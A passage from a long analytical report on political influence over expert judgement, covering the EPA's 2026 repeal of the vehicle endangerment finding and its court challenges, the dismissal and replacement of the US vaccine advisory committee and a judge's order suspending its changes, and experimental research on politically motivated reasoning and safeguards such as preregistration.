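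### When futility would be a good argument

The formula for the action threshold treats acting as a way to avoid the hazard. Vehicle limits would avoid only a fraction of it, so the calculation needs another term. Let H be the total harm from future warming if the projections are right, r the share of it that the limits would prevent, C the cost of the limits, and p the probability that the projections are right. The limits are worth having if p × r × H is greater than C, or

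**p > C / (r × H)**

The EPA says the repeal will save over $1.3 trillion, or more than $2,400 per vehicle, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *Regulatory Reset*. This example uses $1.3 trillion as the cost of the limits (C) and assumes they would prevent 1.5% of the harm from warming (r). If warming would do $300 trillion of harm, the limits would prevent $4.5 trillion of it, and they are worth having if the probability of that harm (p) is above 29%. If warming would do $50 trillion of harm, they would prevent only $0.75 trillion and are not worth having even if the harm is certain.

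Someone who accepts all of mainstream climate science could therefore still oppose the limits as a waste of money. Counting only harm to Americans, or giving less weight to harm in the distant future, would make that position easier to defend. But the position needs an estimate of H, which the agency did not offer. The agency calls the costs "immense" and the benefits "de minimis", the legal term for too small to matter, yet says it did not rely on its analysis of costs and benefits. OSHA did not offer such an estimate in the benzene case either, though it was arguing for a limit. The costs are also disputed. The groups that sued say the standards would have saved drivers money on petrol, according to The Independent's *Public health, green groups sue EPA over repeal of rule*.

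### What Congress decided

The legal case for the rescission is stronger than the argument that regulation would be futile. Between 1965 and 2009 the EPA used this section of the Act in at least fifteen final rules, all about local or regional pollution. In 2008 the agency warned that regulating greenhouse gases under the Act could "touch every household in the land". Between 2007 and 2009 Congress considered but did not pass a climate bill that would have given the EPA express authority to regulate them. The Supreme Court has since twice limited how broadly the EPA can apply the Act. In 2014 it largely rejected an extension of greenhouse gas permits to factories and power plants, and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it struck down a plan to shift electricity generation away from fossil fuels.

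The EPA argues that the vehicle limits resemble that plan, because many manufacturers could realistically meet the 2024 limits only by selling more electric cars. On this view, elected legislators should decide whether to replace the petrol engine, and an agency should not infer that power from a few general words written in 1965. The Kentucky Attorney General made the same argument in a comment on the proposal and added that the science had "only gotten worse" for the finding since 2009, a claim the agency did not need for its final rule.

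The main obstacle for the EPA is *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The agency correctly points out that the justices interpreted "air pollutant", not "air pollution", and never ordered it to find danger. But the Court sent the case back so that the EPA could decide whether greenhouse gases from vehicles contribute to climate change, an instruction that would have had no purpose if climate change could never count as air pollution under this section. The Act also says that effects on "welfare" include effects on weather and climate, which is hard to reconcile with a law limited to local exposure. The 2007 majority addressed a version of the futility argument too, saying that agencies do not usually solve enormous problems in one step and that a small reduction still counts. Because that passage concerned whether Massachusetts could sue, it does not directly settle what "contribute" means, and the EPA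 has some room to argue the point.

Opponents also told the EPA that the major questions doctrine counts against the withdrawal, because removing the basis for most federal climate regulation is itself a major decision, and Congress has had nearly two decades to overrule the 2007 decision and has not done so. The EPA answered that giving up a power is different from claiming one. That seems right about the doctrine, which is meant to stop agencies from taking power that Congress did not give them, but it does not help determine what the Court decided in 2007.

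### The challenge in the D.C. Circuit

A coalition of 17 health and environmental groups sued on 18 February 2026, the day the rule appeared in the *Federal Register*. A second coalition, of 24 states, 10 cities, five counties and several other governments, sued on 19 March, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. In April both coalitions asked the EPA to reconsider. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, they objected that the agency had relied on technical analyses it performed after public comment had closed. The objection has some force, because critics could have questioned the 50% discount and the choice of 1% as the cutoff, though more comments might not have changed the temperature figures. Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* that environmental and health groups brought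 another suit in June over the agency's procedure.

The main case has moved slowly. On 22 April the D.C. Circuit set deadlines for preliminary motions only and said it would deal with the main briefs later. One of the motions asked the judges to suspend the repeal while the case continued. In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), Menton, a lawyer who supports the repeal, suspects the judges of stalling until 2029, when a Democratic president might take office and reverse the repeal. Watts Up With That? complained that by mid-August the judges had still not decided the preliminary motions or set a schedule for the main arguments. The challengers caused part of the delay by asking to postpone those arguments until June so that the EPA could answer their petitions.

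The repeal took effect on 20 April and stayed in force while the request to suspend it was pending. US emissions will probably keep falling despite the repeal, though more slowly, according to Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*.

The law firm Davis Polk expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, where none of the five justices in the 2007 majority still sits. If the EPA wins, the Court's reasoning will affect whether a later administration can restore the limits under this section. A ruling that accepts the EPA's reading of "air pollution" would prevent that unless Congress changed the law or the Court overturned its ruling. If the justices accept only the futility argument, a later administrator could redo the calculation and decide that 3% of the warming is enough to count.

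## The US vaccine advisory committee, 2025–2026

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and began appointing replacements. The new committee weakened the advice on two vaccines, and in January 2026 the CDC cut the childhood schedule without consulting the committee. A federal judge suspended these changes in March. Kennedy lost the use of the advisers he had chosen under the same law that Chris Wright broke when he set up the Climate Working Group. The judge ruled on whom the CDC had to consult and who counts as a vaccine expert, not on whether any child should get a particular vaccine.

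### What the committee does

ACIP has advised on vaccines since 1964. Its work groups review the evidence and report to the full committee, which votes in public. The CDC director then adopts, changes or rejects the committee's recommendations. *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, by the government's lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026), lists several laws that tie coverage and funding to these recommendations. Under these laws, private insurers and Medicaid must cover recommended vaccines, veterans' benefits follow the committee's schedule, and the Vaccines for Children programme buys from the committee's list.

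If the committee recommends a vaccine as routine, doctors give it unless there is a reason not to. The committee can instead recommend "shared clinical decision-making", where there is no default and the doctor and patient (or parent) decide together.

In 2010 the committee adopted GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence. The encyclopedia article *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* lists its four levels, from very low to high. Reviewers normally start randomised trials at high and mark them down for problems such as bias. The committee later added a framework called Evidence to Recommendations for matters that a rating cannot settle, such as cost and whether people will accept the vaccine. It considered the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, for adults aged 27 to 45. It found that the benefit varied between individuals and that routine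 use would be expensive, so it left the choice to doctors and patients. Members rated the evidence in one step and set something like a threshold for action in the other, and outsiders could see both steps.

### What "fairly balanced" means

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires an advisory committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and for the work it has to do. The law is also meant to prevent the appointing official or any special interest from inappropriately influencing the members. In 2020 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, let scientists sue under this law over an EPA policy from Trump's first term that barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory panels.

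Balance cannot require a seat for every opinion, or every panel would look like Thabo Mbeki's AIDS panel, where dissenters held far more than their share of the seats. But the Act does not specify which opinions deserve a seat, and the First Circuit accepted that an agency can balance a panel in many different ways.

### Seventeen members removed

On 27 May 2025 Kennedy bypassed the committee and told the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 members, citing their financial ties to drug companies, according to The Defender (*HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags On*). The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against vaccine policy. The lawyer Aaron Siri, who also supported the dismissals, complains that the old members promoted vaccines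 with little regard for safety (*My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*).

Financial ties can bias an adviser, so a secretary may reasonably remove someone who has them, but they are a poor reason to dismiss all 17 members at once unless all 17 had serious ties. Kennedy announced the first replacements two days later, although selection under the committee's own plan usually took about two years and included a public call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a steering committee review. Because that process checked for conflicts, a secretary worried about them had a particular reason to keep it.

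Kennedy later barred representatives of medical organisations from the work groups, saying they belonged to "special interest groups". He appointed more committee members in September 2025 and in January and February 2026.

### The votes on COVID-19 and hepatitis B

In its first contested vote, in June 2025, the new committee opposed the use of thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, in flu vaccines. In September it moved COVID-19 vaccines for adults and children from routine use to shared decision-making. In December it voted 8–3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, to individual choice when the mother has tested negative for the virus.

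There was a reasonable case for relaxing the COVID-19 advice. By 2025 most children had already been infected, healthy older children rarely became seriously ill, and the mRNA vaccines occasionally caused heart inflammation in young men. The case was weaker for babies, who are hospitalized with COVID-19 more often than older children. Newborns are too young for the vaccine and depend on antibodies from their mothers, which is a reason to vaccinate during pregnancy.

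Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management at MIT who led the committee's COVID-19 work group, had co-authored two papers on the mRNA vaccines that had not yet been peer reviewed. One compared deaths among Floridians who received Pfizer's vaccine with deaths among those who received Moderna's, a comparison that cannot by itself show that either is more dangerous than no vaccine. The other compared fetal losses after vaccination early in pregnancy with the number the researchers expected, so its result depends on the accuracy of that number.

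About 90% of babies infected with hepatitis B at birth develop a lasting infection, which can destroy the liver decades later. Supporters of the change argued that a baby whose mother tests negative is unlikely to be exposed to the virus in its first weeks, that countries such as Denmark vaccinate only babies at higher risk, and that the original trials followed babies for too short a time. Opponents answered that hospitals sometimes miss or misread a mother's test, that babies can also catch the virus from relatives who don't know they carry it, and that decades of use have shown no serious harm except rare allergic reactions.

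If one in 50,000 of these babies caught the virus without the birth dose, a rate chosen only for illustration, 3.5 million births a year would lead to 70 infections, about 63 of them chronic. Whether a committee member considers that too many depends on how safe they think the vaccine is, and the old framework would have required members to record that judgment.

### From 17 routine vaccines to 11

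On 5 December 2025, the day the CDC announced the hepatitis B vote, President Trump told the health department to "fast track" a review of other countries' vaccine schedules and bring the American one closer to theirs. On 5 January 2026, the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of vaccines the agency routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11. The vaccines against rotavirus, flu, hepatitis A and meningococcal disease were among those that lost routine status. O'Neill acted on the advice of three other health officials, including the heads of the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), without consulting ACIP. He also cited talks with officials in Japan, Germany and Denmark.

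Children's Health Defense and its co-appellants argued in *Appellants’ Emergency Motion Under FRAP 8 (a)(2)(A)(ii), for Relief Pending Appeal* (2026) that the new schedule did not eliminate any vaccines and the United States still recommended more vaccines than similar countries. Anders Hviid, of Denmark's national infectious disease institute, objected that Denmark and the United States are very different and that "public health is not one size fits all", as quoted in Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks*.

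Both arguments have some force. How hard to press parents to vaccinate against rotavirus is largely a choice about where to set a threshold. But whether a Danish schedule would protect American children equally well is a factual question, which depends on things like how many mothers get tested for hepatitis B and how easily families can see a doctor. Trump had also chosen the direction of the change before the review began, and O'Neill bypassed the committee whose job was to check such claims.

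### The order of 16 March 2026

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical groups sued in July 2025 and widened their case as the policy changed. Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) lists the four actions they ended up challenging: the May directive on COVID-19 vaccines, the new appointments, three of the committee's votes and the January schedule. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, suspended three things until he could give a full judgment.

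| What Murphy suspended | His main reason | Did the government appeal? |
|---|---|---|
| The January schedule | The CDC must at least consider the committee's advice, and it did not explain why it skipped this step | No |
| The new committee's votes | They came from members whose appointments he had suspended | No |
| 13 of the 15 appointments | The committee was probably not fairly balanced, and Kennedy had ignored the usual selection process | Yes |

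The judge did not suspend the May directive, because either it was not a final decision or later changes had superseded it. The medical groups had challenged only three votes, but the suspension covers every vote the suspended committee took, according to Groom Law Group's *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*.

The government had argued in *Defendants Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that vaccine recommendations are at the CDC's discretion, so courts cannot review them. At a hearing, Murphy asked whether that would still hold if the CDC decided measles was good for people and sponsored "measles lunches" to spread it. The government's lawyer said it would. Murphy answered that a judge would have little trouble deciding whether such a policy helped prevent disease, the statute's stated purpose.

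The government also claimed that the schedule had no legal consequences of its own. This was harder to believe because Kennedy had warned on social media in August 2025, when the AAP published a separate schedule, that recommendations that differed from the CDC's list "are not shielded from liability" under the federal vaccine injury law. Murphy's order quotes the post.

To suspend the schedule, Murphy also had to find that it would cause harm that a later ruling could not repair. He based this finding on financial harm, because doctors were working unpaid to discuss vaccines that had been routine, and their organisations were spending money to advise them. He made no finding about how many children would fall ill, just as the Supreme Court had struck down the benzene limit without deciding how many workers benzene would kill.

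### Who counted as an expert

Murphy concluded that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. He assumed that the two who joined in February were qualified, because they had arrived after the medical groups filed their motion. Of the other 13, he found that six, including a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency physician, had no relevant experience. Three more had some, but not enough to be experts. He did not find the remaining four unqualified, but suspended them because he considered the whole appointment process tainted.

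The three borderline members are Levi, Robert Malone and Catherine Stein. Malone worked on early mRNA technology in the 1980s and 1990s, which Murphy considered too long ago. Stein is an epidemiologist with 115 peer-reviewed publications and more than twenty years of research on tuberculosis and other infectious diseases. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, criticised Murphy in *Murphy's Law* (2026) for dismissing such careers. Levi told The Defender that he didn't understand how a judge could think himself qualified to assess the members.

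The objection is a good one for these three. Much of the work of judging a vaccine's safety is comparing people who had it with people who didn't, which epidemiologists do for a living. No law specifies how many papers on vaccines someone must have published, or how recently, to count as an expert.

It is much weaker for the other six. Murphy took his standard from ACIP's charter, which Kennedy had signed. The charter says that members shall be authorities with knowledge of immunisation and public health, or with expertise in using vaccines, researching them or assessing their safety. A judge can check a surgeon's CV for such experience without having an opinion on hepatitis B. Murphy also said that the members might have more experience than he could see, but the government had relied only on the short biographies on the committee's website. Siri thinks the members had plenty of relevant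 experience. He blames the Justice Department for not filing their CVs, and suspects that it wasn't really trying to win.

If a higher court counted all three borderline members as experts, nine of the 15 members would have relevant experience, and it would be much harder to call the committee unbalanced. Under the committee's plan, members should have a mix of specialties and perspectives, including on consumer issues, so not every member needs to be a vaccine researcher.

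Expertise is only part of balance. A panel of 15 accomplished vaccine researchers who all agreed with Kennedy would meet the charter's expertise requirement but could still be badly unbalanced. The medical groups had accused Kennedy of packing the committee with people who shared his views, but Murphy did not decide whether Kennedy had improperly influenced it.

### The EPA's science boards in 2021

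Kennedy's defenders also point out that other administrations have replaced whole panels. In 2021 Michael Regan, who ran the EPA under President Biden, removed all the members of two science boards, one of which advises on air pollution. Advisers appointed under Trump sued, claiming the new boards were not fairly balanced, and a federal district court ruled against them. Malone and his wife, Jill Glasspool Malone, raise this case in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* and wonder why the government's lawyers made so little use of it.

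The EPA precedent is a good answer to the claim that removing every member is unlawful in itself, but it is a weaker defense of what Kennedy did next. Regan's EPA publicly invited nominations and let the dismissed advisers reapply. The main complaint against the new EPA boards was that they lacked scientists from industry, which is an argument about balance among specialists. Murphy objected that most of Kennedy's appointees were not vaccine specialists at all, and that Kennedy had skipped the public call for candidates.

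The defenders are right that both parties replace advisers they inherit. Trump's second administration removed the Biden-era members of the EPA's panels in 2025. If every new administration does this, advisers will have less reason to tell the next administration anything unwelcome, even if each replacement is lawful.

### The appeal

The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments, and in June 2026 it asked the First Circuit to expedite the appeal. The medical groups replied that the government itself had stalled for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. In July the government asked Murphy to pause his proceedings until the appeal was over, arguing in *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026) that the First Circuit's ruling might make further litigation pointless.

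Woodward and Zorn argue that an appointment is not a final decision that a court can review. In their view, the committee's membership harms nobody, because its recommendations have no effect until the CDC director adopts them. Anyone harmed should challenge the director's decision. They add that Murphy should have suspended no more appointments than were needed to restore the balance.

The medical groups had themselves supplied part of this argument. In February, Murphy (2026) asked in *Scheduling Order* whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act still applied to ACIP. The Supreme Court had said in 2025 that a similar panel on preventive care stopped being an advisory committee once Congress let it issue binding recommendations. The groups answered that ACIP was still advisory because its recommendations take effect only when the director adopts them. They needed that answer to rely on the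 Act, but it makes it harder to show that the appointments themselves hurt anyone. The government has a similar difficulty, because it says both that the "architecture of the national immunization system" is frozen without a working committee and that the choice of members has no legal consequences.

The First Circuit heard the case on 6 October 2026. Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained his legal authority for blocking the appointees, and that it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address" (Cyprus Mail, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* also describes judges puzzled by parts of the order. Andrew Pincus, representing the medical groups, answered that the suspension protects public health.

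Barron doubts the remedy, which is the most vulnerable part of Murphy's ruling. Murphy could have suspended only the members he found unqualified, or told Kennedy to restore the balance himself. In *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate*, Malone accuses Murphy of evading the Supreme Court's 2025 limit on nationwide injunctions. That objection seems less promising, because a federal statute expressly lets courts postpone an agency's action while they review it, if the action is reviewable.

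Even if the government wins, the old childhood schedule will stay in force for now, because that part of the order isn't under appeal. But the committee could then meet and vote on the same vaccines again.

### A committee that cannot meet

Murphy knew that his order would stop the committee from working. "How can a committee meet without nearly the entirety of its membership?" he wrote, as quoted in BioWorld's *Judge pauses Kennedy’s changes to ACIP, vaccine schedules*. ACIP has not met since December 2025.

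Jaffe (2026), in *How a Gaggle of Vaccine Trade Groups Got a Federal Judge*, complains that Murphy left nobody able to change the schedule, because the CDC director cannot act without the committee and the committee cannot meet. He also reads the order as allowing the director only to accept or reject the committee's proposals. Murphy left that question open, holding only that the director must at least consider the committee's advice.

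Kennedy could also have ended the deadlock by appointing a new committee through the normal process. Siri, who is on Kennedy's side of the dispute, makes this point. UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* reports that experts quoted by The Guardian made it too. Matthew Zorn told the First Circuit that any new panel would put the government "right back in court". That is probably true, but a panel chosen through a public call, with CVs on file, would be much easier to defend. Later in October the CDC asked for nominations, according to The Defender. The First Circuit had not yet ruled.

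New vaccines have gone without recommendations. On 5 August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. Ron Kroening, a 63-year-old with asthma, paid $40 for it because, he says, his insurer would not cover a vaccine that ACIP had not recommended (IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*). Insurers may cover it voluntarily, but a recommendation would require them to do so only from the start of a later plan year. A recommendation in December 2026 could require coverage from January 2028, and one a month later could require it only from January 2029. UA.News reports that pharmacists in some states also cannot give a vaccine the committee has not recommended.

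## Experiments on political identity and the reading of evidence

Critics on both sides of the vaccine dispute suspected that politics had decided who counted as an expert. Court records can rarely confirm this, because the two sides usually look at different evidence and want different things. An experimenter can give people of different politics the same evidence, change only the conclusion it supports, and see whether their judgement changes too. It usually does, but researchers disagree about why, and about whether skill and training reduce the effect.

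### Who counts as an expert

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studies what he calls cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's values. He places people on two scales, one running from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community. In the United States, people who favour hierarchy and individualism tend to be conservative and to doubt environmental risks, while those who favour equality and community tend to be liberal and to worry about them.

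Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asked about 1,500 US adults to imagine helping a friend decide whether a book's author was a real expert. The fictional author had excellent credentials, including a post at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some people read an extract in which he called climate change an established danger, and others read one in which he called the evidence unsettled.

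When the author warned of danger, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were the less accepting group, by over 50 points. People who judge experts this way will sincerely believe that most experts agree with them, so telling them about a scientific consensus may not change their minds.

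The subjects had only a short extract and a list of credentials, and could not check the author's work. His conclusion was one of the few things they could judge him by, so it may have been reasonable to use it.

### The same numbers for a skin cream and a gun law

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) used a task with a correct answer. They showed 1,111 US adults the results of an invented skin cream trial and asked whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or to get worse, than people who didn't.

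| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The patients who used the cream did worse than those who did not. Of the 298 who used it, 223 got better, or 75%, compared with 107 of the 128 who did not use it, or 84%. Readers can easily conclude that the cream works if they compare counts instead of these rates. They may see that 223 users got better and only 75 did not, which ignores the untreated patients, or that 223 is more than 107, which ignores that more than twice as many patients used the cream.

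Other subjects saw the same four numbers with different labels. Cities replaced the patients, a ban on carrying concealed handguns replaced the cream, and the outcomes were a fall or a rise in crime. The arithmetic was equally hard, so any extra errors had to come from the subject matter. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half the subjects in each version, so that the correct answer supported gun control in some tables and counted against it in others.

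The design tested whether the public disagrees about risk because people cannot follow the evidence or because they use their abilities to defend their group's position. People who are good with numbers should disagree less if the first explanation is right, and more if the second is.

59% of the subjects got the answer wrong. Among roughly the top tenth on a test of numerical skill, 75% were right about the cream but only 57% about the gun law. Political views made no meaningful difference to answers about the cream. On the gun law, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it suited their politics than if it didn't. The gap for less numerate people was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues inferred that people check the arithmetic only when they dislike the tempting answer, and that checking helps only those who can do the arithmetic.

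The difference between the two gaps is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 4. Few subjects were highly numerate. A tenth of the sample is about 110 people, and dividing them among four versions of the table and two political sides leaves about 14 in each group. The statistical model used the whole sample, but this required assuming that the effect of skill followed a regular pattern.

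### What the replications found

Later researchers have mostly failed to confirm that numerate people are more biased. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a large sample in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) and did not find the effect. Preregistered means that they published their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the best result. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists three other studies from 2020 to 2022 that did not find the effect either.

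Two of those studies did find political bias, though. Lind and colleagues ran an experiment on refugees and crime with 1,015 Swedish adults. People with a national outlook were 18 percentage points more likely than people with a global outlook to read the table correctly when it linked refugees to more crime, and 20 points less likely when it linked refugees to less crime. People with better numerical skills were less biased. Connor and colleagues found bias about immigration among Western Europeans, but did not find that it increased with numerical skill.

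Ballarini and Sloman were the first to report a failed replication. A guest post published by Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) disputed whether their study was a convincing test of the original claim. This is a fair question about any replication, because a sample with few highly numerate people could easily miss the effect. Matthew Nurse and Will Grant also reported finding the effect in Australia, with data about climate change. But Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand designed a study in 2023 to meet the objections to earlier replications. They used a large sample representative of US adults and again found no link between numerical skill and bias.

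Some of the remaining bias may come from people misreporting what they understand. When Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood (2018) offered some subjects a small payment for a correct answer to a similar problem, the political gap shrank. Some people had evidently read the table correctly but given the answer they preferred. However, the payment also made subjects who had to report an unwelcome result more likely to doubt that the study was credible.

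### Honest disagreement about a stranger

In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2022) objected that most of these experiments fail to separate two causes. Liberals and conservatives differ in group loyalty, but also in what they already believe about guns or the climate. A prior belief can affect how someone judges new evidence even if they do not care which side is right.

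Suppose Clara is 90% sure that climate change is dangerous, and David is 90% sure that it is not. Both think that an unknown author has a 50% chance of being reliable. They expect a reliable author to be right 90% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. The author then says that climate change is dangerous.

- Clara expects a reliable author to say this with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and an unreliable one with probability 50%. The chance that he is reliable rises to 82 / (82 + 50) = 62%.
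- David expects a reliable author to say it with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. For him, the chance falls to 18 / (18 + 50) = 26%.

They now differ by 36 percentage points on the same man's reliability, although both followed the same rule and neither wanted a particular answer. Much of the disagreement in Kahan's experiment on experts could have arisen this way. The gun experiment has a similar problem, because someone who gets a surprising answer has a good reason to check the arithmetic.

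To separate the two causes, Tappin and colleagues ran three studies in which they measured people's prior beliefs and adjusted for them. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but its effect was no larger among sophisticated reasoners. Sophistication did seem to strengthen the influence of prior beliefs. Survey answers measure beliefs only roughly, so the adjustment is imperfect. People may also have taken their prior beliefs from their party, in which case adjusting for those beliefs hides some of the political influence.

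This objection makes it harder to recognise an override. One warning sign in the test was an official examining unwelcome studies more strictly than welcome ones of the same kind. Honest officials will do this to some extent, because surprising results deserve a second look, but they should also adjust their beliefs. After reading the author's warning, Clara should be about 95% sure that climate change is dangerous, and David should go from 10% to 21%. If an official in David's position reads several independent warnings and remains at 10%, that needs some other explanation.

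### Judges, lawyers and law students

Most of these subjects were ordinary citizens, who lose nothing by misreading a table. To test people whose job is to judge, Kahan, David Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave legal problems to 253 sitting judges, along with 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

In one problem, subjects had to decide whether people who left water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. Some read that the containers were for migrants crossing the border illegally, and others that they were for workers building a border fence. The containers' purpose is politically charged but should not affect what "litter" means.

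The public's answers varied with their values, and the law students were only slightly less biased. The judges' and lawyers' answers did not vary with their values. Yet the judges were as divided as the public about climate change and legalising marijuana. The researchers concluded that legal training and experience protect people from bias only when they reason about law.

If they are right, a judge may interpret a statute fairly but still be biased about whether a chemical is dangerous. The experiment also does not show that judges are neutral in court, because its problems were short and hypothetical, with no precedent to set. Miles and Sunstein found partisan voting in real challenges to agency decisions, perhaps because ordinary legal reasoning often leaves more than one answer open in cases that reach an appeals court.

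Scientific training does not always provide similar protection. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe two experiments on researchers who reviewed work in their own field. In the first, psychologists read one of two manuscripts that differed only in whether they concluded that student activists had better or worse well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when it concluded that activists had better well-being. In the second, Norwegian researchers read an invented study of relations between a majority and a minority, and thought its design was better when the conclusion favoured left-liberal views.

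### Seventy-one teams and one question

Borjas and Breznau studied how researchers' politics might affect their results. They used data from an earlier project in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they wanted immigration laws to be stricter or looser. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

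On average the teams' results differed little, but 11.9% of the estimates from anti-immigration teams were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% from pro-immigration teams. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size, Borjas and Breznau found a clear difference between the two groups' average results. Five choices explained about two-thirds of it, including which countries to include and whether to count the immigrants living in a country or those arriving each year. Each choice was defensible, much like the decisions of the pathologists who read the dioxin slides.

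The original project had found that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Borjas and Breznau replied that its main analysis had adjusted for the teams' modelling choices, through which politics could affect the results. This is a good criticism, because the adjustment would hide such an effect, just as adjusting for driving speed would hide whether impatient drivers arrive sooner.

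Their own result is fragile, however. Only nine of the 71 teams counted as anti-immigration. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but traced the result largely to how Borjas and Breznau had classified disciplines. Four teams that contradicted the hypothesis were each alone in their category. Adjusting for a category with only one team removes that team's influence on the estimated effect of ideology, because any difference between it and the other teams is attributed to the category. When Auspurg and Brüderl reclassified the disciplines so that these four teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

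In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau denied that they had made a coding error and stood by their conclusions. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The new rule in economics* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science), mocked a table in their reply that starred results with p-values below 0.20, instead of the usual 0.05 or the 0.10 that many economists also use. He thought they should simply have said their data were noisy.

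Borjas and Breznau also tried 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect in 88% of them, using the 0.10 cutoff. Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 and found no effect in 81, according to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. These counts mostly reflect which models each side considered reasonable. A few months earlier, Auspurg had argued that a few well-chosen models test a result better than billions of regressions, according to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025). Auspurg and Brüderl have the better statistical case, because the effect depends on how four teams are classified. But a sample with nine anti-immigration teams could easily miss a real bias, so the failure to find one is not good evidence that researchers are neutral.

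### From the laboratory to the ministry

Officials might do better than the public in these experiments, because other people check their work and their mistakes have consequences. Or they might do worse, because they can lose their jobs for contradicting their party. Two experiments tested people who make or prepare policy.

Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) showed 954 Danish politicians tables comparing public and private services. The politicians were more likely to misread a table that conflicted with their attitudes, and giving them more evidence increased the influence of those attitudes. Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri (2019) tested staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry. These staff, whose job is to give impartial advice, also interpreted data in line with their ideology.

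These results make it unlikely that the bias exists only among people who answer surveys for a small fee, but they do not measure how large it is in a real decision. A civil servant assessing a chemical has weeks rather than minutes, and must usually show the work to colleagues, lawyers and the companies affected. Laboratory subjects also receive all the evidence at once. The Soviet leadership could prevent people from collecting or publishing evidence, and experiments on reading tables do not measure that kind of influence.

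### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Training helps when it teaches a method that fits the question, as it apparently did for judges interpreting statutes. General skill with numbers makes people more accurate, but most studies do not show that it makes them less partisan. A government that wants an impartial reading of a cancer study therefore has little reason to expect one from a clever generalist.

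Telling people to be fair seems to achieve little. In an experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984), students with strong views on the death penalty read studies about whether it deters murder. Asking them to be objective did not reduce their bias, but asking whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result did. The subjects were students in a single session, but an agency could easily put the question on every review form. Reviewers could also assess a study's methods before seeing its results, which would have prevented the bias among the psychologists and the Norwegian researchers.

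Good evidence for **preset methods** comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials funded by the US government's heart institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Researchers then had to register their main outcome in advance, and only 2 of the next 25 trials reported a significant benefit. Other things changed over the same period, and the bias probably came more from wanting a successful trial than from politics. But registration prevents researchers from choosing an outcome after seeing the data, whatever their motive, though it does not ensure that the preset method is a good one.

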